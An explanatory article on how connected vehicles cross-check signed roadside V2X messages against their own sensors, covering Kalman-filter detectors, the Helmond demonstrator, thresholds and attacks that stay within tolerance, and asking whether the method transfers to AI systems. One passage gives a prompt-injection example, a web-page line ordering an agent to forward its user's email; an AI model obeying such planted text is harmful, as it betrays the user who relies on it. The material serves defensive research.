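# Cross-checking roadside messages against a vehicle's own sensors, and whether the method can protect AI systems from false inputs

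## Why a correctly signed message can still be false

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the exchange of short radio messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users such as cyclists and pedestrians. Communication from infrastructure to vehicles is called I2V. It is useful mainly because it can cover places a car's own sensors cannot, as when a camera on a pole covers a corner that an approaching car cannot see around. But a car that brakes or drives on because of such a message depends on the message being true, which cryptography alone cannot establish. Engineers therefore add a cross-check, in which the receiving vehicle compares the claim with other evidence about the same fact, most directly from its own radar, lidar (a laser range sensor) and cameras. AI systems that read sensor feeds, retrieved documents or the outputs of software tools also act on outside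 claims, which raises the question of how much of this method works for them.

### One intersection and its messages

Van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues (2023), in *SECREDAS*, describe a small example of the problem, a field demonstrator at an intersection on the Automotive Campus in Helmond, the Netherlands. A human driver was responsible for safety throughout. A camera covers the whole intersection, and a detection algorithm finds road users in the image and passes their positions to a roadside unit, a radio that broadcasts them to nearby vehicles.

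Suppose the roadside unit reports a pedestrian on the crossing, but an approaching car's sensors show the crossing empty. A parked van may be hiding the pedestrian from the car, the roadside unit's camera algorithm may have mistaken a shadow for a person, or someone may have broken into the unit. Ignoring a real pedestrian is the worse mistake, but braking hard for one who does not exist risks a rear-end collision.

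The car in this example receives several types of message, each containing a different kind of claim. In an awareness message, a vehicle reports its own position, speed and heading. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) explains that the American version, the Basic Safety Message (BSM), carries the same information as the European one, the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM).

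A collective perception message (CPM) lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected, including people and cars with no radio of their own. It gives each object's distance, speed and dimensions. It can also describe the sensors' range and viewing angle, and list areas that the sender reports as free of objects. So a CPM can report a pedestrian who is not there, or report a crossing as empty when someone is on it.

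Traffic lights broadcast their signal phase and timing in SPaT messages. A companion message called MAP describes the lanes so that a car can tell which signal applies to it. A camera can confirm that a light is green now, but not that it will stay green for six more seconds. A hazard warning, known in Europe as a DENM, reports an event such as a traffic jam or a slippery road.

### What the signature proves

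Every sender signs its messages. A vehicle signs with its private key and attaches a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the matching public key. The receiver verifies the signature with the public key, then follows the chain of authorities up to a root it already trusts. If anyone changes the message on the way, verification fails. A tamper-resistant chip protects the private key, and vehicles use short-lived pseudonyms so that outsiders cannot track them by their certificates.

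Certificates also carry permissions, which limit the kinds of information a sender may broadcast. However, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehaviour Detection; Release 2* (2020), a report by the European telecommunications standards body, notes that receivers need not compare a message's content with the sender's permissions, so some messages that are not genuine may get through.

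A valid signature shows that a certified sender produced the message and that nobody altered it afterwards. The signature is valid even if the position given in the message is wrong. ETSI therefore concludes that certificates cannot prevent attacks on the meaning of the data, and Ansari and colleagues call false data with a valid signature "authenticated-but-wrong data".

A valid sender can end up broadcasting false information in several ways. In one Helmond scenario, attackers take over the roadside unit's communication and send collective perception messages (CPMs) containing false objects. In another, they control the traffic light broadcast and report a green light for every approach at once. A compromised roadside unit could also announce false speed limits, roadworks or lane layouts.

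An attacker can get a false message signed without controlling the roadside unit or having the signing key. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe an intruder who gains control of a vehicle's internal data network and overwrites the sensor values before they reach the radio, which then signs them as usual. Similarly, if a manipulated image fools a camera's detection algorithm, the broadcast is false even though everything downstream of the algorithm works correctly.

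Ordinary faults can also make a correctly signed message false. A bad GPS receiver can make a car report the wrong lane. In an example from the Helmond team, a bag of ice close to a sensor can make a car broadcast warnings of a slippery road in midsummer. The standards call both faults and attacks misbehaviour. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines a misbehaving station as one that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether it is faulty or malicious. This makes sense for the receiver, because knowing the sender's motive does little to help a car that is about to brake for something that isn't there.

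An attacker who wants to invent ten cars with awareness messages needs ten pseudonym certificates, but with CPMs one certificate is enough, because a single message can list many objects. Ansari and colleagues identified 16 attacks on the CPM service and rated two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. These ratings may understate the risk to receivers without the recommended defences. Nearly all the attacks were easy to reproduce without special hardware, and the ratings were lower partly because the attacks scored low on stealth, a score that assumes receivers already run those defences. Most of the defences need redundant information from honest neighbours or extra sensors.

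### The European levels of check

ETSI's 2020 study TR 103 460, still at version 2.1.1, sorts checks on awareness messages into four levels. The reporting specification, TS 103 759, reached version 2.2.1 in January 2026 and uses five classes. The first four closely match the study's levels. The fifth is mostly a separate class for comparisons between senders, some of which the study had placed at Level 3.

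| What the receiver compares the message with | 2020 level | 2026 class | Example of a suspicious awareness message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on plausible values | 1 | 1 | A passenger car reports more than 70 m/s (252 km/h) |
| Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | 2 | 2 | The position changes faster than the reported speed allows |
| The map and local surroundings | 3 | 3 | The reported position is not on a road |
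| Onboard sensors | 4 | 4 | The reported position disagrees with lidar or radar |
| Messages from other senders, or other message types from the same sender | partly 3 | 5 | Two vehicles report the same position |

The checks in the first two rows take little computation and need only the messages. They catch broken equipment and careless attackers. One such check detected the all-green attack at Helmond by comparing the signal phases with the lane layout and finding that conflicting directions had green together. But an attacker who keeps the false data consistent will pass. For example, one check rejects any object in a CPM that lies beyond the sender's stated sensor range. Ansari and colleagues point out that an attacker whose sensors reach 100 metres can write 200 into the range field and then report objects at 190. A single receiver cannot refute the stated range from the message.

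Comparison with onboard sensors brings in a measurement that the sender does not control, but it gives other parties the weakest proof of any check. A vehicle that detects misbehaviour can report it to a central Misbehaviour Authority, which may revoke the sender's certificate. For the first two levels of checks, the evidence is the suspect's own signed messages, which the reporter cannot forge. For Level 4, the sensor comparison, the evidence is the reporter's account of its own readings, which ETSI says "may be forged with minimal effort". That risk is acceptable for a car deciding whether to brake, because it has its own radar readings, but not for an authority deciding whom to exclude from the network.

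The standards also offer the least coverage for cases like the pedestrian example. The 2026 specification has dedicated reporting formats for European and American awareness messages and for hazard warnings, but none for CPMs or SPaT messages. It doesn't cover how the vehicle itself reacts. The interoperability tests that ETSI (2023) published as TS 103 918 cover the first two classes, and only for awareness messages. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) sets the reporting format. The Federal Highway Administration planned tests based on it for June 2026, again for awareness messages, according to the US Department of Transportation newsletter *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026).

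### Where vehicles receive these messages today

Roadside broadcasting is already in use in the United States. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) sets technical rules for C-V2X, the cellular-based radio that is replacing an older Wi-Fi-like system in the 30 megahertz reserved for road communication. USDOT's *ITS JPO at 2026 ITS America Conference & Expo* (2026) describes the Michigan Department of Transportation's operational V2X deployment along the M-1 corridor and Interstate 94, and a Texas team's roadside units at intersections in Houston. In Arizona, the Maricopa County project covers 750 signalised intersections and about 400 emergency, freight and transit vehicles, according to ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*.

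There are fewer receivers than transmitters. A 2025 USDOT presentation lists one deployment with about 1,100 roadside units but only 275 to 300 onboard units, 75 to 100 of which are on bicycles. No federal rule requires carmakers to install onboard units, and the road safety agency NHTSA (2023) withdrew its proposal to require vehicle-to-vehicle radios in new cars.

It is harder to establish whether production cars act on the messages. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) reports on readiness demonstrations in Texas and Utah in July and August 2026. They included vehicles with V2X integrated by the carmaker as well as vehicles with aftermarket units, and the systems warned drivers about red-light violations and vulnerable road users. During heavy rain in Texas, the V2X system kept transmitting the status of traffic signals that drivers could barely see. But the department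 describes only information and warnings for drivers. It does not mention any production car that brakes or steers by itself in response to a roadside message, or say how many cars on sale receive such messages.

Europe has a longer record of shared specifications. C-Roads, which coordinates deployment there, now has participants from 21 countries, according to the congress session *10 years of C-ITS deployment in Europe* (2026). Its services combine short-range roadside units with cellular networks (C-Roads, *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe*, 2025). Progress varies by country. ERTICO's *Commission report on progress and new priorities for ITS deployment*, which summarizes the European Commission's 2026 findings on intelligent transport systems in general, describes deployment as uneven despite more than €850 million of EU investment between 2014 and 2025. An undated trade article,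 Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X*, reported that Volkswagen's plan to fit the technology across its whole range seemed to have stalled. It predicted growth from 2026 because European safety ratings would start to reward the technology.

Today, a false roadside message would probably lead to a false warning to a human driver. The danger is greater when an automated vehicle uses the same message directly to control its driving, and the cross-check has to handle that case.

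### The parts of a cross-check

Every cross-check has the same six parts, whatever the sensors and messages involved:

- The reference is the evidence against which the vehicle checks the claim. For the Helmond pedestrian, that means the car's own radar and camera detections.
- A common form expresses both claims in the same units and coordinates, for the same moment.
- The comparison produces a residual, the difference between the received measurement and the value that the vehicle predicted for it.
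- The threshold is the size of disagreement above which the check raises an alarm.
- Attribution decides which of the disagreeing sources is wrong.
- The response is what the vehicle then does, such as ignoring the message, slowing down, warning the driver or filing a report.

A check can fail even when both sources are accurate if their data are not first put into a common form. Suppose the CPM puts the pedestrian 40 metres ahead of the car and is 0.3 seconds old on arrival. At 50 km/h the car has covered about four metres in that time, so comparing the two positions directly would show a four-metre disagreement. The vehicle has to project the older position forward to the time of the newer one. The Helmond team did this with a Kalman filter, a standard method of predicting motion from noisy measurements.

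Setting thresholds requires similar care, because sensor accuracy changes with distance and weather. To limit false alarms, Van der Ploeg and colleagues recommend confidence intervals and thresholds that adapt.

Detecting a conflict between two vehicles' reports does not identify which vehicle is responsible. If vehicle A reports an object in an area that vehicle B also covers, and B reports nothing there, A may have invented the object or B may have deliberately omitted it. Ansari and colleagues suggest raising the suspicion level of both. The receiving car's own sensors do not automatically settle the question, since attackers can jam or fool those too.

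An attacker can exploit how a car responds when messages conflict with its sensors. Ansari and colleagues describe a car that gives equal weight to its own sensors and V2X messages, and enters a fail-safe mode when they conflict. An attacker reports a stationary phantom vehicle ahead and sends a false emergency-braking alert. The car's sensors find nothing, so the check correctly registers a conflict and the car enters fail-safe mode. This disrupts its driving without the car accepting the phantom vehicle as real.

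### Outside material in AI systems

Many AI systems similarly depend on outside material. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for a question and a language model answers from them, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. An agent is a language model that calls tools such as search engines, databases or other programs, reads their outputs and takes actions. Other models read sensor feeds directly, as the camera algorithm at Helmond does. All of these systems can receive false data through a channel that works as intended. For example, the right database can return a wrong figure over an authenticated connection. A cross-check may be able to test that figure, because it is a claim about the world and other evidence may bear on it. In prompt injection, by contrast, someone places text in an input so that the model treats it as an instruction. A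 line on a web page might, for example, order an agent to forward its user's email. An order is neither true nor false, so comparing it with a reference yields no residual, and defences against injected instructions need other methods.

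## How a vehicle tests a roadside report against its own sensors

*Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (van der Ploeg, Smit and colleagues, 2021) reports simulation tests of the detector that the Helmond demonstrator later used for its pedestrian check. The detector runs in the receiving vehicle and is meant to catch a hacked roadside unit that misreports a pedestrian or cyclist. The car may brake unnecessarily if the unit places a pedestrian waiting at the kerb on the crossing, or may fail to brake if it places a crossing pedestrian at the kerb. The unit can also report the right position with a false speed or heading, which would cause errors in software that predicts where the pedestrian will go next.

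The car tracks the pedestrian with radar, lidar and a camera, and the detector treats the roadside unit as a fourth sensor. The detector tests each sensor separately, so it can remove a bad one while the car keeps tracking the pedestrian with the others. A simpler design would monitor only the combined estimate from all four, but once that estimate is wrong, the car can do little more than warn the driver or bring itself to a safe state.

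### Predicting what each sensor should report

The reference in this check is a running estimate of the pedestrian's movement, built from all the sensors together. It consists of six numbers: two position coordinates $x$ and $y$, the heading $\theta$, the speed $v$, the turning rate and the acceleration $a$. A motion model carries the estimate forward from one time step to the next. For the first coordinate, the model is

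$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k\cos(\theta_k)\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_k\cos(\theta_k)\,\Delta t^2 + w_k$$

Here $k$ counts the time steps, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $w_k$ is a small random term for whatever the model leaves out. The equation for $y$ has sines in place of the cosines. If a pedestrian walks straight ahead at a steady 1.4 m/s and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, the model moves them 7 cm forward at each step.

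The model keeps the acceleration and turning rate constant, apart from the random terms. Van der Ploeg and colleagues justify this on the grounds that pedestrians and cyclists move fairly slowly and smoothly. The assumption is reasonable over a twentieth of a second, but people sometimes stop suddenly or step back onto the kerb. When they do, every sensor's readings will briefly differ from the prediction even though no sensor is faulty.

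An extended Kalman filter maintains the estimate. The ordinary Kalman filter requires linear equations, and the extended version handles the sines and cosines by approximating them with straight lines near the current estimate. At each time step it does the following:

1. It applies the motion model to the last estimate. It also increases the uncertainty attached to the estimate, since the pedestrian may not have moved as predicted.
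2. It works out what each sensor should report if the prediction is right. For the radar this is a position, and for the lidar and camera a position and velocity. For the roadside unit it also includes the heading and turning rate.
3. It subtracts this predicted measurement from the actual one to get the residual, $r_k = u_k - h(\hat{X}_{k|k-1})$, where $u_k$ is the measurement, $\hat{X}_{k|k-1}$ is the predicted state and $h$ converts a state into a measurement.
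4. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement: $\hat{X}_{k|k} = \hat{X}_{k|k-1} + K_k r_k$.

The factor $K_k$, called the Kalman gain, determines how far the estimate moves toward the new reading. It is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy. For a single quantity the gain is $P/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the sensor noise. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway.

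The fourth step creates a weakness because the roadside unit's reports help form the estimate that the detector uses to test the unit's next report. A false report therefore partly corrupts that estimate until the detector removes the report.

Converting coordinates can introduce another error. The roadside unit reports positions on a map, while the car's sensors measure positions relative to the car. To compare them, the software needs the car's position. If that position is wrong by a metre, every roadside report will seem to be a metre off, so a bad GPS fix in the car can look like a hacked roadside unit.

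### From residual to alarm

A single residual is a poor basis for an alarm, because sensor noise makes every residual differ from zero. The detector therefore averages the squared residuals over a window of $n = 30$ samples:

$$\hat{r}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k-n}^{k} r_i^2$$

Squaring the residuals stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out. It also gives large residuals more influence, so one residual of 2 m adds as much to the sum as four residuals of 1 m.

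The detector calculates this average separately for each quantity that each sensor measures, and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.18 for positions and headings, and 0.7 for velocities and turning rates. These thresholds apply to squared values, so they correspond to a steady disagreement of about 0.42 m in position, 24 degrees in heading or 0.84 m/s in speed. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found the thresholds by trial, starting from the size of the sensor noise. Lower thresholds would catch smaller faults, but noise would also trigger more false alarms.

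After an alarm, the filter skips the fourth step for the affected quantity, so the false reading no longer moves the estimate. The detector still calculates that reading's residual so that the car can detect when the fault has ended. Otherwise, a roadside unit with a brief glitch would stay excluded for good. Removing the false reading also makes the monitoring more accurate, because the estimate can return to what the healthy sensors show.

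A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the window and threshold work together. It ignores sensor noise and the filter's pull towards the false reading. If a constant position error $e$ lasts for $m$ of the 30 samples, the average squared residual is $m e^2/30$. It exceeds 0.18 when

$$e > \sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 30}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{5.4}{m}}$$

| Samples in the window that contain the error | Position error needed to trigger the alarm |
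|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 m |
| 5 | 1.04 m |
| 10 | 0.73 m |
| 20 | 0.52 m |
| 30 | 0.42 m |

A large error therefore triggers the alarm almost at once, but a smaller one has to persist; by the same calculation, a constant error of 1 metre needs six samples. The paper does not state the time between samples, but it describes an error that affects a single reading as lasting 0.05 seconds, which suggests 20 readings per second. The full window would then cover 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres. A 1-metre error would trigger the alarm after 0.3 seconds, or about 4 metres of travel.

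The window also delays the car's return to using the roadside unit. A single reading 3 m off adds 0.3 to the average, which is more than the threshold, until it drops out of the window. So one bad reading can exclude the unit's position data for about 30 samples.

Other detectors accumulate evidence without a fixed window. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) uses a cumulative sum for vehicles that pool their detections. It keeps a separate total of mismatches for each sender and object, and starts a closer check when the total reaches a limit. A missing report counts as a mismatch only if the object's location is visible to the sender. To avoid false alarms from uncertain distant observations, the method ignores new evidence about objects that are far from all the cooperating vehicles. It checks whether a sender reported an object at all, whereas the Kalman filter tests how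 far a reported position is from the predicted one.

*Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control* (Keijzer, Jarmolowitz and Ferrari, 2021) uses a stricter method than trial and error to set thresholds, deriving them from the largest errors that the sensors and the vehicle model can have. In its simulation, cars cross an intersection without signs or lights. Each car receives the control input of the car ahead by radio, and an attacker alters that value on the way. The receiving car runs a model of both vehicles and calculates upper and lower limits for the model's error, assuming there is no attack. If the lower limit ever rises above the upper one, the assumption must be false, and the car raises an alarm.

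Keijzer and colleagues, unlike Van der Ploeg and colleagues, prove that their test never raises a false alarm as long as noise and modelling errors stay within limits known in advance. Real sensors sometimes exceed such limits, for example when a stray radar reflection shifts one reading by several metres. Limits wide enough to allow for such errors would also let larger attacks go undetected.

### Results of the 50 simulated tests

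Real data on such attacks are very hard to find, so van der Ploeg and colleagues built the intersection in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. When each attack began, the pedestrian was in view of the roadside unit and all the car's sensors. The simulated position noise had a standard deviation of 3 cm for the radar, camera and roadside unit, and 0.67 cm for the lidar.

The team injected three types of error. In the formulas below, $u_k$ is the roadside unit's correct reading at step $k$ and $\hat{u}_k$ is the falsified reading that reaches the car.

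- An **instant** error affects a single reading: $\hat{u}_k = u_k + e^I$ at one time step, and no error before or after it.
- A **bias** adds the same error to every reading for as long as the attack lasts: $\hat{u}_k = u_k + e^B$.
- A **drift** grows with time: $\hat{u}_k = u_k + (\hat{u}_{k-1} - u_{k-1}) + e^D$. The part in brackets is the error from the previous step, to which the attacker adds a little more.

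The team left out two other patterns, extra noise and short bursts, because it considered them intense, short-lived versions of these three. It also left out missing data, which the tracking software handles separately.

| Error type | Tests | Size of the error | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 10 | 0.1 to 10 m | 0.05 s |
| Bias | 20 | 0.1 to 3 m | 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2.5 s |
| Drift | 20 | 0.1 to 3 m/s | 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2.5 s |

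The detector found 36 of the 50 injected faults (72%). It also raised a false alarm about a healthy measurement in three tests (6%). The faults it missed were either too small to exceed the threshold or too short to raise the average over the window.

The 72% figure depends heavily on which faults the team chose. They spaced the fault sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale to find the order of magnitude at which detection begins. For the bias tests, this gives sizes of about 0.10, 0.23, 0.55, 1.28 and 3 m. The smallest two would hardly change a decision to brake, but they account for eight of the 20 bias tests. The same detector would have scored higher on attacks that moved a pedestrian from the kerb to the middle of the lane.

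All 50 tests contained an attack, so the 6% measures how often an attack on one source also led to an alarm about another. The paper does not report how often the alarm would sound in ordinary driving, when nothing is wrong. A manufacturer would need that figure before it let the detector influence the brakes.

The detector also seems to have been more sensitive than in the simplified calculation. If the drifts grew at the stated rates in metres per second, the position error never exceeded 0.42 m in 21 of the 50 tests, yet the detector missed only 14 faults. Noise and the filter's response may have enlarged some residuals. The drifts may also have grown faster than the stated rates, since the formula adds the drift term at every sample. The table of trigger sizes therefore illustrates how the window works, but the detector's real limits may be lower.

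### Why a large fault makes healthy sensors look faulty

Large faults are easy to detect, but they also caused the false alarms about other sensors. Van der Ploeg and colleagues explain that the detector takes time to react, so the false reading enters the estimate before the alarm removes it. A large enough fault shifts the estimate so far that accurate readings from the other sensors no longer match the prediction.

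Suppose the roadside unit reports a pedestrian 10 m from the true position, and this reading enters the estimate once with a gain of 0.3. The estimate moves 3 m in the wrong direction. The next radar reading is accurate, but it is about 3 m from the prediction. Its squared residual alone adds 9/30, or 0.3, to the radar's average, so the detector flags the radar as well. If the roadside error were 1 m, the estimate would move only 0.3 m and the radar's average would stay far below the threshold.

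The team expected this effect to grow when the car has fewer sensors, and repeated the tests without radar and lidar, leaving only the car's camera and the roadside unit. The detector still found 68% of the faults, only two fewer than before. But false alarms about healthy measurements rose from three to 11, or from 6% to 22% of the tests.

The noise settings help explain the increase. A Kalman filter weights each sensor by the inverse of its noise variance, and the simulated lidar had about one twentieth of the other sensors' variance. If all four sources report equally often, the roadside unit contributes only about 4% of the weight given to position measurements. With only the camera and the roadside unit, it contributes half. This rough calculation ignores the weight of the filter's prediction, but it shows how much the car's position estimate had relied on the lidar.

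The method can therefore detect a fault without correctly identifying its source. With two sources, the detector nearly always detected the same faults as before, but it was more likely to flag the healthy camera as well. A car that then discards both sources loses track of the pedestrian. The team acknowledges that the method needs redundant sensors, because the pedestrian carries no sensor that measures their true movement, and suggests adding known or predicted intentions to the motion model. How many honest sources a receiver needs is a more general attribution problem.

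The alarm also does not show whether a fault comes from a hacked roadside unit, a badly calibrated camera or an error in converting the coordinates.

The tests left network delays, lost messages, and the link between the detector and the car's steering and brakes for later study. Every reported test falsified the position, although the detector also has thresholds for speed and heading. The pedestrian was also in full view of the car, which is when the car needs the roadside report least.

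### The field demonstration at Helmond

In the SECREDAS project, van der Ploeg and colleagues combined this detector with several others on real equipment at the Helmond intersection. The installation included the roadside camera and roadside unit, controllable traffic lights, and test vehicles with V2X radios. Pedestrians carried smartphones and ultra-wideband tags, small radios that let the roadside equipment locate the pedestrians precisely. The team staged five attacks.

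| Attack | How the system detects it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A hacked roadside unit sends false objects | The car compares the objects with its own sensor data, using the Kalman filter | The car warns other vehicles through the roadside unit |
| A hijacked car announces that it is stopping, then runs a red light | Receivers check its awareness messages against earlier messages and sensor data | Other vehicles receive a warning, and the roadside unit asks the traffic lights to flash red or orange |
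| A hacked traffic light reports green in every direction | An algorithm finds conflicting green signals | The roadside unit sends a warning and asks for flashing lights |
| A hijacked car approaches a pedestrian | The roadside unit compares the car's messages with its measured movement | The pedestrian's phone gives a warning, and the unit asks for red lights |
| Manipulated images reach a car's front camera | A second model looks for unusual activity inside the image-recognition network | The car warns others and deletes its own certificates |

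The 2021 detector was designed for the first attack. When the car finds that reported object data, such as a velocity, conflict with its own measurements, it sends a hazard warning to the roadside unit. Other vehicles then receive the warning, and a second car approaching the intersection shows it on its dashboard display. In the simulation, the car protected only itself, by dropping the false measurement from its estimate. Here it also alerts vehicles that may not have the pedestrian in view.

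This extension could let a faulty or hacked car discredit a working roadside unit with the same kind of warning, because the second car, like a Misbehaviour Authority, cannot verify the first car's sensor readings.

In the fourth scenario, the roadside unit checks the vehicle's messages. A hijacked car may report a gentle stop in its awareness messages while it drives through the red light. The roadside unit can detect the mismatch because its camera independently measures the car's movement. The receiver therefore doesn't have to be a vehicle, as long as it can measure the same fact as the sender.

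In the fifth scenario, an attacker manipulates the camera images that the car uses to check roadside reports. A disagreement with the roadside unit may then mean that the car is wrong rather than the unit. The defence records the internal activity of the neural network that interprets the images, and a classifier decides whether that activity looks normal. It does not compare the camera with another sensor.

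The responses also had limits. The roadside unit could request flashing lights after an attack on the traffic light system, but van der Ploeg and colleagues note that it could not guarantee them, because the system receiving the request is itself under attack. The right response to an attack on the vehicle's internal data network remained unclear. Shutting down the network would disable essential components, so the team suggests restricting the car's operation, for example by lowering its speed limit, or stopping its V2X broadcasts.

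The demonstration showed that the messages, detectors and warnings could work together at a real intersection with real vehicles. The team left quantitative assessment to future work and reports no detection rates, false alarm rates or reaction times from the field, so the performance figures for the pedestrian detector come only from the simulation. The team proposes the technologies as driver-assistance features.

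### Later detectors with measured results

The closest later quantitative results are for messages between vehicles. *Local misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2025), a deliverable of the Italian FuSeCar project, describes a way to check awareness messages against a car's onboard sensors. The car first determines whether the reported position is within sensor range and whether another vehicle blocks the view. If the position is in range and the view is clear, the car looks for a detected vehicle within 2 m of that position and raises an alarm if there is none. The method uses no motion model and no window of past residuals.

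The 2 m tolerance allows for much larger errors than the earlier simulation included. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues cite experiments showing that automotive sensors can be wrong by up to 1 m. They added another metre for GPS errors, while noting that GPS can be off by 1 to 5 m among tall buildings. The pedestrian detector's threshold corresponds to a steady disagreement of only 0.42 m, which was workable in the earlier simulation because the simulated noise was a few centimetres. With the errors that the FuSeCar team expects, this threshold could cause constant false alarms, and a higher one would let larger attacks through.

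Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues tested their method in simulated traffic against an attack called SixPack v2, in which the attacker pretends to brake suddenly, then gradually brings its reported position back to its real one along a plausible path. Attackers made up 5% of the vehicles, and the team ran each configuration 100 times. The sensor check reached a precision of 1.0, meaning essentially all its alarms were correct. F2MD, a widely used framework that relies on the plausibility of the messages themselves, had a median precision of just over 0.4 when 10% of the other vehicles took part in detection. This fell to about 0.25 when all of them did, because the extra reports brought more false alarms.

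However, precision does not count missed attacks, and the check will accept any false position within 2 m of a detected vehicle. The sensors' reach was also short. One version of the check covered a cone 20 degrees wide and 35 m long, and the other covered an ellipse extending 35 m along the road but only 3 m to each side. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 35 m in about two and a half seconds. A roadside report is most useful when it arrives earlier than that, and a pedestrian at the kerb could easily be outside either area.

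Other projects have come closer to the roadside case but have not published comparable figures. In *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025), simulated vehicles exchange lists of detected objects. Where the vehicles' fields of view overlap, the receiving car checks whether the reports agree and updates a trust score for each sender before combining the data. In one scenario, a sender reported a nonexistent vehicle at a T-junction. In another, a sender had its own position and orientation wrong. The method identified and excluded the misbehaving vehicle in both.

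The French research institute IRT SystemX has tested detection on the road. Its *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes a module, developed with Renault Ampere and other companies, that detects malicious V2X data and alerts the vehicle's security system. The institute presents the test as the first such demonstration on both a real vehicle and a simulation platform, although the Helmond team had already run its detectors on real vehicles. The publication gives no detection or false alarm rates.

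One later project has results based on real traffic, but its detector runs in the roadside infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System Achieved up to 96 Percent* (2026) summarizes work that used 278 pairs of vehicle trajectories from Ann Arbor, Michigan. Live detection was 92.86% accurate for attacks on V2X communication and 96% accurate for what the department calls time-interference attacks, with an average of 1.4 seconds' early warning for the latter. These figures are not directly comparable with the 72% from Helmond's detector, because accuracy counts correct decisions about normal traffic as well as about attacks.

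Detectors without any sensor comparison can score even higher. *CARdea*, by Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues, tests only whether the position, speed and acceleration in a car's messages fit together. In 108 hours of simulated traffic, the system detected an average of 95.35% of anomalies across seven attack types, with a false alarm rate of 0.55%. The first stage takes about 0.1 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer. But Pesé and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the attacker falsifies all three values consistently. A sensor comparison can still catch that attack if the receiving car can detect the sending vehicle. False alarms could also be frequent. If the 0.55% rate applies to each one-second group of messages, a car would get about 20 false alarms an hour for every vehicle that stayed within radio range.

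None of these rates measures what a car would do after an attack. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) explains that researchers often generate attacks in simulation and then run detectors on the recorded messages. Recorded traffic cannot react to the detector, so a late alarm cannot cause a collision and a false alarm cannot cause needless braking. The paper's framework therefore records each vehicle's physical state and the commands it selects alongside the messages. Redmill and Srinivasan also tested detection together with driving. They simulated a car turning right at a four-way intersection, with a stopped vehicle hidden from view and a false vehicle reported in the messages. The car identified the sender of the false report and avoided the real obstacle.

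## False reports small enough to pass

A check that compares roadside messages with a car's own sensors must tolerate some disagreement, because the two never agree exactly, even without an attack. The detector in the Helmond team's simulation allowed a steady error of about 0.42 m, and the FuSeCar check allowed 2 m. An attacker who knows the tolerance can keep every false report inside it. The damage then depends on how wide the tolerance has to be and whether small errors can add up to a dangerous one.

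### Why two honest sources disagree

Suppose a roadside unit and an approaching car both report where a cyclist is on the map. Both make measurement errors, and the car adds any errors in its own position and heading when it converts its lidar reading to map coordinates. If the two clocks differ, the cyclist also moves between the two measurements. When these errors are independent, their variances add up:

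$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{unit}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sensor}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{GPS}}^2 + (D\,\sigma_\theta)^2 + (v\,\sigma_t)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the disagreement, $D$ is the distance to the object, $\sigma_\theta$ is the uncertainty in its direction (in radians), $v$ is its speed and $\sigma_t$ is the uncertainty in timing. An error of one degree in direction shifts an object's estimated position sideways by 17 cm at a distance of 10 m, but by 1.2 m at 70 m. A clock offset of 0.1 seconds matters little for a pedestrian, who walks 14 cm in that time, but a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m.

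The gaps between messages add to the timing problem. Vehicles send awareness messages one to ten times a second (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2026, *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*), so a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 14 m between messages.

The FuSeCar team dealt with these problems when it moved its detector from simulation to small onboard computers. *Implementation of local misbehavior detection algorithm on embedded devices* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2025) describes software that pairs each message with a lidar snapshot within a limited time window and converts both positions to the same coordinates. If the conversion is briefly unavailable, the software skips the update, because an outdated conversion could make an accurate message look false.

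Averaging over time removes only some of the disagreement. The average of 30 independent readings has about a fifth of the noise of a single one. But a GPS error caused by reflections from buildings can last for many seconds, and averaging doesn't remove it. A roadside camera avoids this error because it stays at a known position. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues give this as one reason to let roadside equipment check vehicles' messages.

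### What a lower threshold costs

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Assume that disagreements between honest reports and the vehicle's sensors along one coordinate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, and that the check raises an alarm whenever a single disagreement exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold | Honest reports that trigger an alarm | False reports missed, error of 2 m | False reports missed, error of 4 m |
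|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 m | 4.6% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 0.3% | 84% | 16% |

An error equal to the threshold goes undetected about half the time, since noise is as likely to reduce the disagreement as to increase it. With a threshold of 2 m, the check catches nearly all false reports only when the attacker's error reaches about 4 m.

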